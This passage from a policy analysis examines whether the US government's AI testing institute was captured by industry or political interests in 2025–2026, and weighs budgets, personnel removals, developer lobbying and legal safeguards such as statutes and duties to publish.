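In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead the institute. According to Transformer, the White House removed him after four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic because the company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology.

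The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked somebody else. An earlier version of the article said he would leave the institute, but a published correction removed this. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

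All these accounts rely on unnamed sources for the reason he left. They disagree about whether he had formally become director and whether the White House or the department made the decision, but they agree that the department had chosen him and that he was gone within days. His employment history was public, so if the White House learned of it only after he started, the department had probably not cleared the choice with the president's staff.

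His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, about three months into the job, as a Commerce spokesman confirmed. According to Axios' *Scoop*, an unnamed Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. But in April a department spokesman had introduced Fall as "the next Director" and promised that he would bring the scientific leadership the institute needed. The statement, as Mitchell quotes it, does not describe the appointment as temporary. Fall may still have planned a short stay, and there is no public evidence that anyone forced him out.

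Arvind Raman, an engineer who had become director of NIST on June 30, also took over as acting director of the institute. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks," but on November 8 the Associated Press reported that there still wasn't one. The 210-day limit on acting officials applies only to posts that need Senate confirmation, so Raman could fill both jobs indefinitely. An institute's director can normally take a disagreement to the head of NIST, but Raman holds both positions, so the institute has nobody senior whose only job is to speak for it.

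White House officials may have had a formal say in the institute's work since the spring. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an October 12 report by The Information, a technology news site. A senior Commerce official told the site that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage the institute jointly. If this is right, the invitation came around the time of Burns's removal, and Cairncross would have been helping to run the institute with Lutnick's consent when he reportedly told it to stop publishing in June.

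The same report described a plan to move three unnamed senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department meant the institute's leaders had to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

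The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former officials said that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from retaliation. The article does not name the office or say whether the three officials had moved, so it supports the October report without confirming its details. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute.

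Under this informal arrangement, the institute still officially belongs to NIST and answers to Lutnick through Raman. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect people closer to the president to get attention and money for it more easily.

On October 4 Trump announced another group with authority over AI policy, a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* also names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office as leaders. The article does not list Kratsios, Cairncross or anyone from the institute among them. The institute's staff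 may therefore have to satisfy several superiors who disagree about who is in charge of testing AI.

### More money for the institute, less for NIST

In June 2026, one week after the reported order to stop publishing, NIST officials presented a plan to more than double the institute's budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) proposes raising it from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal year 2027, which began that October. The table compares the institute's funding with that of NIST's laboratories, in millions of dollars.

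| | 2025, enacted | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested | 2027, House committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| The institute | 10 | 10 or 11.0 | 28.0 | no separate figure |

Under the request, the laboratories would lose $114.7 million, or about 14 percent, while the institute would gain $17.0 million. The institute's money appears to be part of the laboratory total. If so, the rest of the laboratory budget would fall by almost 16 percent, and the institute's share of the total would rise from 1.3 percent to 3.8 percent. NIST planned to protect AI along with a few other fields, such as quantum computing and biotechnology.

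Press reports give the institute's current budget as $10 million, while Gates and Szakal give $11.0 million. Congress's wording probably explains the difference. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the agreement for fiscal year 2026 set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million to expand NIST's AI work through the institute. The $10 million is therefore a limit on one source of funding, and NIST may well have added about $1 million from its general laboratory funds, though Gates and Szakal do not explain their figure. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the institute also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, so its funding stayed level through a change of president, a renaming and the loss of its first director.

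Congress had already protected NIST once from the administration. For fiscal 2026 the White House asked for $325 million less than NIST had received in 2025, according to MeriTalk, and the Senate Appropriations Committee put the proposed cut to research and standards work at $150 million. Congress rejected the cuts by 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, and the laboratories' funding fell by less than 2 percent. The agreement also limited agencies' ability to reorganize or move money out of the programs it lists. This gives the institute a little of the protection a statute would, but only for a year at a time.

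The House bill for fiscal 2027 would give NIST's laboratories slightly less than the administration requested. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the figure at $725 million, which is $119 million below 2026. The subcommittee approved the bill on April 30, and the full appropriations committee approved it on May 13 by 32 votes to 28, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The House total for the account that funds the laboratories is much higher, at $1 billion, because it includes $274.6 million for local projects that members of Congress requested.

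These figures do not show how much the House committee wanted to give the institute. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also gives no amount for the institute in its opening summary, which recommends $81.06 billion for the whole bill and expresses support for research on AI and other fields at NIST and two other science agencies. On November 8, more than a month into the new fiscal year, the Associated Press still reported the institute's budget as $10 million a year, so the institute does not seem to have received the proposed increase.

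The administration has nevertheless kept supporting the institute. In July Kratsios told a House hearing that it "can certainly benefit from more resources," because experts who can test AI models earn far more in private companies. A bill to establish the institute in law would provide $20 million a year, less than the administration had requested. Kratsios's part of the White House has also sought more control over the institute. Under the October plan, he would be one of the two officials supervising its senior staff.

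Gates and Szakal list several purposes for the $28 million: testing commercial AI for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyzing Chinese models, assessing the state of AI progress, and speeding the adoption of American AI abroad. The institute could do nearly all of this without publishing anything, so Congress might pay for much more testing while the public learns less from it than it did in 2024.

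The institute would remain small even with the increase. The Associated Press puts its current budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. By that estimate, $28 million would be roughly a third of the British budget. According to Transformer, the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

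## Whether the US institute was captured

In 2026 the White House reportedly forced out the institute's new director and stopped its reports, which is fairly good evidence of political override. Capture by threat requires more than override. An interest group must want the change and be able to reach the institute's political superiors, the institute must see a threat and change its conduct, and the group must gain.

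There is good public evidence of a channel and a threat. The evidence of a gain is circumstantial, and so is the evidence that the institute changed anything out of fear rather than on orders. No evidence has emerged that a company or investor asked for the order to stop publishing.

### Investors in the White House

The case for capture begins with technology investors who opposed safety regulation. Marc Andreessen, a cofounder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in a 2023 manifesto that a campaign against technology had gone by names including "trust and safety" and "risk management." He and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in 2024, and their firm later launched the super PAC Leading the Future. When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, the firm recommended policies to help "Little Tech," its term for startups, compete.

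Trump gave two investors the main AI posts in the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became his AI czar, and Sriram Krishnan, who had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became senior policy adviser. The Associated Press notes that their expertise was in technology investment, not in evaluating AI models. Investors who wanted a weaker institute therefore had contacts in the White House whom they could lobby by phone without leaving a public record.

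The known uses of such access mostly led to more government scrutiny of AI. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Krishnan was on the team that helped persuade Google, Microsoft and xAI to let the government test their models before release. Those agreements gave the institute more models to test. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Amazon took concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although he does not directly oversee AI testing. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, which suggests it was not trying to protect the industry from bad news.

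The timing also weakens the case against the two advisers. Sacks had stepped back from daily work and Krishnan had announced his departure before June 9, 2026, when the press reported the order to stop publishing. Sean Cairncross, the official named in that story, had worked for the Republican Party, not for an investment firm. But investors kept their access. Sacks joined the president's technology advisory council. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* lists Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz who heads the government's personnel office, among the leaders of the group Trump announced in October.

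A company can also oppose regulation without opposing the institute. When fighting mandatory rules, it can point to the institute as proof that voluntary testing works. The main press accounts of the decisions about the institute mention no request from an investor to silence it.

### What the developers asked for

Leading developers asked the new administration to keep the institute. In March, Anthropic (2025) urged the White House to "preserve" it and build on its testing agreements. It also wrote that the government first needed the capacity to gather evidence of critical national security risks, and should require developers to test for those risks if the evidence showed them. A company wanting a lenient tester would be unlikely to ask for this, although stricter rules might also burden Anthropic's rivals.

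OpenAI's submission a week later is better evidence for capture. In it, Christopher Lehane, the company's vice president for global affairs, suggested "reimagining" the institute as part of a voluntary partnership between companies and the government (Lehane, 2025). The table compares his proposals with the tasks the Commerce Department gave the institute that June.

| OpenAI's proposal, March 2025 | The institute's new role, June 2025 |
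|---|---|
| A single "front door" to the federal government | Industry's "primary point of contact" in the government |
| Purely voluntary cooperation | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Tests of foreign models for back doors and malign influence | Tests of foreign systems for back doors and "malign foreign influence" |
| Diplomacy to encourage "pro-growth" rules abroad | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation |
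| Liability protection and relief from state AI laws | Not included |

Much of this striking resemblance has other explanations. The institute already relied on voluntary agreements in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model in January 2025, which made foreign models an obvious thing to test. OpenAI proposed the diplomacy as part of its export policy, not as a job for the institute. The administration received more than 8,000 submissions (Lima-Strong, 2025, *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*), so almost any plan would have resembled some of them. When the final AI Action Plan came out in July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected Anthropic's own submission.

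The developers seem to have helped save the institute. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (March 2025) attributed the institute's survival to pushback from Congress, support in the technology industry and the technical skills of its staff. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from an advocacy group, also credited support from lawmakers, industry and the public. OpenAI again called for a stronger institute in early June 2026, about a week before the press reported the order to stop publishing. The Associated Press says the company asked policymakers for more money for the institute.

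Not every developer preferred the institute to the alternatives. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called that summer for an independent, industry-led body to oversee advanced AI. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry supervises its own brokers. Such a body could take over some of the institute's work.

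These requests show that AI companies did not want the institute gone, though the companies may have wanted it well funded and quiet. In its submission, OpenAI asked for "strong protections" for information that companies share, and it hoped to exchange voluntary testing for relief from state laws. An institute that tests privately, helps companies with foreign regulators and publishes mainly on Chinese models would suit an American developer very well, and by late 2026 the US institute looked a lot like that.

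Still, OpenAI's request could cover trade secrets without covering test results. A developer may also want good results published, because buyers are more likely to believe a government laboratory's tests than the company's own.

### Threats the institute could see

The institute had reason to feel threatened within weeks of Trump's return. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) says that on the new administration's first day, the White House personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing their probationary employees. Such employees, mostly recent hires with less protection than other civil servants, made up most of the institute's staff. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported in February that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings. The institute's employees had also not been invited to that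 month's AI summit in Paris.

Outside groups took the threat seriously. Fortune (2025) quoted Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, as saying that closing the institute would do nothing to make American companies more competitive. But the instructions on probationary staff went to the whole government, so they don't show that anyone had singled out the institute at an interest group's request.

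Elon Musk's position was more troubling because he ran the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team whose efforts threatened the institute, and also owned xAI, which had signed an agreement to work with it. Even without any threat from xAI, the institute's staff could work out that an unflattering report on the company might annoy a man with influence over their jobs. However, no public evidence shows that the institute treated xAI more gently than anyone else.

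The removal of Collin Burns in April 2026 was another warning. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, reports that some senior White House figures didn't know in advance that the department had chosen him. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. Anyone considering the post now would have to wonder whether the White House had approved the appointment.

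The institute changed its conduct mainly because its superiors told it to. This differs from anticipatory compliance, in which an agency avoids a subject before anyone orders it to.

The most plausible example of anticipatory compliance is that the institute published mostly on Chinese models in the year before the June order. It may have decided that reports on American products were too risky, or it may just have been following instructions, since the AI Action Plan had called for research on Chinese models. Draft reports on American models that the institute shelved before June 2026 would help settle the question, but none have surfaced. The Associated Press's sources feared retaliation against current staff, but that doesn't show that fear changed the institute's findings.

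### Who gained

One clear gain for American developers is in which models the institute reports on. Since June 2026 it has published reports on two Chinese competitors and none devoted to an American model. A customer comparing products can read a government report on GLM-5.2's weak safeguards but no comparable recent report on its American rivals.

This pattern is weak evidence of capture, because an administration that wanted to beat China would produce it without any lobbying. Suppose an observer puts the chance of capture at 20 percent before considering the pattern. If the pattern would appear 90 percent of the time with capture and 80 percent of the time without it, the observer should raise the estimate only to 22 percent.

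The developers also lost a good deal in 2026. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models lasted nearly three weeks, according to NDTV, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Public test results might have helped the companies dispute such decisions. With the institute sidelined, they had to deal with officials who kept most of their reasons secret.

The investors had different interests from the largest developers. Startups often build on cheap Chinese open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete with those models. Officials considered restricting the Chinese models, and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that Sacks called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" trying to eliminate open-source competition. Reports on the dangers of Chinese models help the two companies he criticized. If investors like Sacks had controlled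 what the institute published, it probably would not have released these reports.

The treatment of Anthropic is especially hard to explain as industry capture. During the company's dispute with the Pentagon, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security." If Anthropic had captured the institute, Burns, its former employee, would presumably have kept the director's job. A rival could have wanted him gone, but there is no sign that one asked for his removal, and he had also worked at OpenAI. In 2026 the government was threatening the company, rather than the reverse. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls weeks before it imposed them.

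Some of Anthropic's critics believe the company captured the government first. In October 2025 Sacks accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that a Biden adviser had hired staff who pushed for policies Anthropic supported, and that the adviser and those staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in the company. The adviser worked in the White House in 2021 and 2022, before the institute existed, so the report offers little evidence about the institute. But officials who believed such accounts could have seen Burns's removal as a way to prevent capture. Appointing a director from a company whose products the institute tests does create a conflict of interest. However, the Commerce Department didn't give that as its reason for removing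 him, and his employer before Anthropic would have raised the same problem.

### Four other explanations

Four explanations don't require a request from an interest group. The administration may have been carrying out its electoral program, objecting to "AI safety" as an idea, or seeking secrecy for national security reasons. Or the institute may have been caught in a rivalry among White House offices. The table shows the outcome to expect under each explanation, with the actual outcome in the last row.

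| Explanation | Budget | Publication | Personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral program | More for competing with China, less for Biden's priorities | Nothing on bias, more on Chinese models | Biden's appointees leave |
| Objection to "AI safety" | Cuts or closure | Few warnings about any model | Nobody from safety-minded companies |
| National security secrecy | More for testing | Nothing that helps an attacker | Security officials in charge |
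| Rivalry among offices | No steady direction | Halts and exceptions | Sudden removals and long vacancies |
| Outcome | Level, with a large increase proposed | Reports on Chinese models, but a reported halt | Burns forced out, Fall resigned, no permanent successor |

The Republican platform of 2024 best explains what happened in 2025. In it, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's AI order, which they accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The administration revoked the order, removed references to bias and responsible AI, and gave the institute tasks related to China. Donors who disliked the old institute may have been pleased, but a president who does what his party promised has not necessarily been captured. The platform explains much less about 2026, because it included no promise of secret testing and Burns was not a Biden appointee.

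An objection to "AI safety" was part of the administration's early thinking. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety." Dropping "safety" from the institute's name fits this objection, and so does rejecting a director from Anthropic, whose public identity is built on safety. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic hadn't tried hard enough to "appreciate the ideological differences."

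But the administration kept the institute and its tests for dangerous abilities, and asked for more money, which is not what we would expect if it had rejected the whole idea. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the institute's new testing agreements that May as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. The government had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities.

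National security secrecy is the best explanation for the order to stop publishing. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to the order in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios 17 days after the press reported it. Budd (2026) points out in *CAISI Letter* that the June executive order created a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models. The executive order assigned the work to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. An unclassified report from the institute could reveal some of what the new process was meant to protect.

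The two July reports on Chinese models seem to be an exception because they described hacking abilities in detail, but they revealed little that attackers couldn't soon learn by testing the open-weight models themselves. Results from an unreleased American model would be more sensitive. The need for secrecy is a less convincing reason for not publishing results on American models already on sale, especially if the findings are favorable or unrelated to security. The institute published results on such models in 2024, usually without enough detail to help an attacker.

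Budd wanted the institute to publish "to the extent possible," rather than make everything public, and argued that its reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His letter also shows that the order had opponents in the president's party.

Rivalry among officials best explains the personnel decisions. Axios reported in June 2026 that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been out of favor but regained influence through his export controls on Anthropic. In the same period, several offices claimed parts of the institute's work. According to NDTV, the White House included the Commerce Department but not the institute when it launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities.

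A struggle like this can easily lead one office to choose a director and another to reject him. It would also explain why the administration proposed to double the budget of a unit it had reportedly just told to stop publishing, though secrecy would too. It doesn't explain the 2025 renaming, which Lutnick announced under Trump's direction and without any visible dispute.

These four explanations cover nearly everything that happened, and each has direct evidence, such as a party platform, a speech, an executive order or officials' complaints about each other. Capture would also have involved a private request from an interest group, and there is no direct evidence of one. But capture could still have worked through any of the four. For example, a developer that wanted to keep a bad result private could argue that publishing it would help China, and an official who already favored secrecy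 would need little persuading.

Capture is more plausible for the 2025 mandate than for the 2026 order. OpenAI publicly proposed a role much like the one the institute got, and its officials had access to the White House. But the company may only have asked for what the administration already wanted. The most useful evidence on the 2026 order would be records of meetings between developers and White House officials in May and June 2026.

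### Britain's renamed institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute faced some of the same politics. On February 14, 2025, days after the Paris summit, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, ministers announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The Labour government wanted investment from technology companies and good relations with Washington, so it had its own reasons not to offend either.

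The British institute kept more of its resources and independence than the American one. It has reported funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. The funding figure is close to the roughly $80 million implied by the Associated Press's comparison with the American budget. In 2026 the British institute worked on the joint report on Kimi K3 and continued to publish its own tests of American models.

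The comparison suggests that a new name and a narrower focus are poor evidence of capture by themselves, since Britain adopted both and its institute kept publishing. The lack of a statute also doesn't seem to fully explain what happened in Washington, since the British institute has no statute either and also relies on voluntary access to models.

Most of the leading developers are American, so a critical report from the British institute is less likely to hurt a British company. British ministers therefore face less pressure to stop such a report. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. The British institute may also hold back findings to keep companies' cooperation, and its long list of publications wouldn't reveal that. Two institutes are too few to separate the effects of money, national interest and political leadership.

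### Pressure on the EU's AI rules

In the European Union, industry's requests are public. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, sets binding rules for companies, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to delay key parts of the law by two years. Meta refused to sign a voluntary code of practice that explained how developers of general-purpose models could comply with the Act.

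The US government pressed the EU as well. In Paris, Vance criticized excessive regulation, and that April the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the draft code. In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. In November Lutnick, the American institute's political superior, told European ministers that easing their digital rules could help them get a deal on steel and aluminum tariffs.

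The Commission first refused to pause the law, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 as planned. That November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and the change became law in July 2026. Most high-risk duties moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved by a year to August 2028. The amendments also tightened the rules by banning AI tools for making intimate images of people without their consent.

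Companies asked for a delay and got much of it, so the evidence of a request and a gain is stronger than it is for the American institute. But the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, which was a good reason to wait even without lobbying. European companies and several member governments had also complained about the cost of the rules, so American tariff threats may have made little difference. Lutnick made his offer days after the Commission proposed the delay.

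The EU also changed its rules through legislation, with a published proposal and votes by elected representatives, and nobody had to intimidate a technical agency. The delay is therefore a better example of ordinary lobbying, perhaps with some foreign pressure, than of capture by threat. It shows that American officials were willing to use economic threats against AI rules abroad, but not whether companies asked the same officials to silence the institute at home.

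## Protecting agencies from political threats, and the price

Neither the British nor the American institute has a founding statute, though Congress considered writing one for the American institute in 2026. A statute is one form of insulation, a legal or financial arrangement that makes it harder for politicians to punish an agency. In Dal Bó and Di Tella's model, rents and loyal parties can protect an individual official, but an agency depends mostly on law and money for protection. Every form of insulation leaves politicians some ways to punish an agency and makes it harder to correct one that has gone wrong.

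### A founding statute

A statute protects an agency's mandate, because a department head can't abolish or reassign work that Congress has assigned by law. The Chemical Safety Board has had this protection since 1990. Every budget Trump proposed in his first term would have closed the board, but Congress funded it each time. However, Trump was slow to replace departing members. By mid-2020, four of the board's five seats were empty and unfinished investigations were piling up.

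A statute is slow to change, which is a drawback in a field where a definition of "advanced model" may be out of date within a year. While it is being written, interest groups can also offer to support a permanent agency in return for a narrower one.

### Money outside the annual budget

An agency with its own income has less to fear from an appropriations subcommittee. OFHEO lacked this protection, and Fannie Mae had tried to use the agency's budget against it. In July 2008 Congress replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which charges fees to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and a group of regional housing banks and spends them without annual approval. Less than six weeks later, the FHFA took control of both companies, which were close to collapse. The companies could no longer threaten their regulator's budget, though the takeover was a weak test of the FHFA's independence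 because the Treasury supported it.

Presidents could still change the FHFA's leadership. In June 2021, on the day the Supreme Court ended the director's protection from removal, President Biden replaced Trump's appointee, Mark Calabria. In 2025 Trump's new director, Bill Pulte, made himself chairman of both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and accused several of the president's opponents of mortgage fraud. He also accused Lisa Cook, the Federal Reserve governor, and Trump cited the accusation when he tried to dismiss her. The FHFA's separate income did not keep it out of politics, and it left members of Congress who objected to Pulte's conduct unable to respond through the annual budget.

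The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), created in 2010, gets its money from the Federal Reserve. Its director decides how much it needs, up to a legal cap. A trade association of payday lenders sued, arguing that this was unconstitutional, but in May 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement seven to two.

Nine months later the CFPB had almost stopped working. Trump dismissed its director, Rohit Chopra, on February 1, 2025. Russell Vought, who ran the White House budget office, became acting director and told the staff to stop nearly all work. He also told the Federal Reserve that the CFPB needed no more money for the time being. In April he tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees, but a judge stopped him, partly because the CFPB could not carry out its statutory duties without them. In July Congress cut the cap on the CFPB's funding almost in half, from about $820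 million to about $450 million a year.

Separate funding protects an agency only while its head wants to spend the money. A president who controls the agency's leadership can have it turn the money down, and Congress can change the funding formula whenever it has the votes.

Fee income can also make an agency dependent on the companies it oversees. The Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from savings banks, and Washington Mutual alone paid up to 15 percent of them. In 2008 one of the office's regional directors let another bank, IndyMac, count $18 million it received in May as if it had arrived by the end of March, which made the bank look healthier than it was. Both banks failed that year, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office. An AI institute that charged developers would depend on even fewer companies. If five companies paid equal fees, each would provide a fifth of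 its fee income.

### Fixed terms

A fixed term can protect an agency's leaders only if the law also limits dismissal. The labor statistics commissioner has a four-year term but no legal protection from dismissal, so Trump could dismiss Erika McEntarfer in a day. The comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. In 2025 the office repeatedly found that the Trump administration had illegally withheld money, and Comptroller General Gene Dodaro still served out his term, which ended that December. The House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting the office's budget by about half, but Congress kept it level.

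Protecting directors from political threats also makes a poor director as hard to remove as a good one. A 15-year appointment made when the US institute began work would last until the late 2030s, and few people's technical knowledge of AI would stay current that long. A term of four or five years would be more sensible. It should not be renewable, because a director hoping for reappointment has a reason to please her superiors.

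*Slaughter* makes it harder for Congress to limit dismissals. In 1988 the Court allowed Congress to protect a lower official with limited duties from dismissal. That exception might cover the institute's director, but it is unclear how much of it remains.

### A legal duty to publish

A duty to publish protects the part of a laboratory's mandate that is most exposed to political threats, its control over its own findings. A 1990 law requires the US government to publish an assessment of climate change at least every four years. After the George W. Bush administration missed its first deadline, environmental groups sued. In 2007 a judge set a new deadline, which the administration met in May 2008. In 2018 the first Trump administration released an assessment on the day after Thanksgiving, when few people would be reading the news. The public could still read its economic findings, which Trump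 said he didn't believe.

The law was less effective against interference while an assessment was still being prepared. In April 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 authors who were preparing the next assessment. A duty to publish can't easily force a government to produce good research, and a court may not rule until long after the deadline.

The duty to publish also has drawbacks for the agency. Some findings would help an attacker, and companies that submit products voluntarily may stop if they can't keep bad results private. The laboratory might also avoid tests that could cause trouble, since the duty covers only the tests it runs.

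A law could reduce the first two problems by requiring the laboratory to list every test it completes, even when it withholds the result. In the earlier example, the laboratory tests 50 of 100 products and its superior blocks all 10 unfavorable reports. A list would let buyers identify and avoid those 10 products, which they otherwise can't distinguish from the 50 untested ones. If the superior also withheld 10 favorable reports because they contained trade secrets, a product with a withheld result would have a 50 percent chance of a defect, compared with 20 percent for an untested product.

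### Superiors who check one another

A legislature can also require two political superiors to agree before either can punish an agency. In Britain, the Office for Budget Responsibility forecasts the economy and public finances. The chancellor of the exchequer, who runs the Treasury, needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the office's chair.

In September 2022 a new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, dismissed the Treasury's most senior civil servant within days of taking office. He couldn't dismiss the forecasters at the Office for Budget Responsibility on his own, but he announced a £45 billion package of tax cuts without the forecast they had offered to prepare. Investors sold British government bonds, partly because nobody had published an official estimate of the package's effect on the public finances, and the prime minister dismissed Kwarteng three weeks later. In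 2024 Parliament gave the office the power to assess such packages without being asked.

Having multiple superiors protects an agency only if they must act together to punish it. If each of two superiors has a 30 percent chance of being hostile, and their views are unrelated, the chance of punishment is 9 percent when both must agree and 51 percent when either can act alone. The US institute's superiors seem able to act alone. Commerce Department and White House officials have both reportedly given it orders, so having more superiors has probably increased its risk. These officials also answer to the same president, so their views are not really independent.

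However, requiring agreement means that an agency may go on as before when it should change, because its superiors disagree. Each superior can then blame the other for the result.

### Several independent testers

If several organizations test the same products, silencing one achieves less. American car buyers have two main sources of crash tests. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* notes that the government's road safety agency shares its crash data with the public. Insurers fund the other source, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In 2012 the institute introduced a test that the government did not run, in which only the front corner of a car hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models did well, and manufacturers redesigned their cars.

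The number of testers matters less than who decides which results the public sees. Suppose a superior has a 50 percent chance of silencing any one tester. Her chance of silencing three unrelated testers is one in eight. Now suppose each tester has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If all three publish, the chance that none reports it is less than 1 percent. If the manufacturer hires all three and publishes only the result it likes best, it has a 49 percent chance of getting a clean report to show buyers.

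The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, would have this problem. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the bill would have the institute certify "independent verification organizations" and require each large developer to retain one as its auditor. The auditors would report to the institute as well as to the company, which should discourage the worst leniency, but a company could still choose the auditor it expected to be least strict.

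Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said at a November event that private testers also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports. A bill he introduced that month would require developers to submit powerful models to the NSA before release. The agency would have 30 days to review each model, with the option of 30 more, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. The NSA would become a second government tester, but as an intelligence agency it would probably publish little.

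### The Obernolte bill

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said he sponsored the House version of an unsuccessful 2024 attempt to write the institute into law (Baksh, 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*). His main argument is continuity, and in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* he calls it "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency for the same work. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported him at the same hearing but wanted the institute to focus on technical standards.

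In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft law of nearly 270 pages. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the institute through 2029 and blocked states from regulating how companies develop advanced models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. They then split it into smaller bills. H.R. 9363, the bill on the institute, had a Democratic cosponsor, Valerie Foushee, and the support of the House Science Committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin. The committee approved it 29–0 on June 25, about two weeks after the press reported the order to stop publishing.

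The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside NIST. Its director would have to evaluate AI systems from the United States and foreign adversaries. The director would also set up voluntary testing agreements with developers, help write voluntary standards, and compare American progress in AI with that of rival countries. The institute could hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. It would have no power to make or enforce rules.

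The House Science Committee also added some tasks. Its *Opening Statement*, the record of the meeting, lists amendments on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and trends in AI systems that do AI research.

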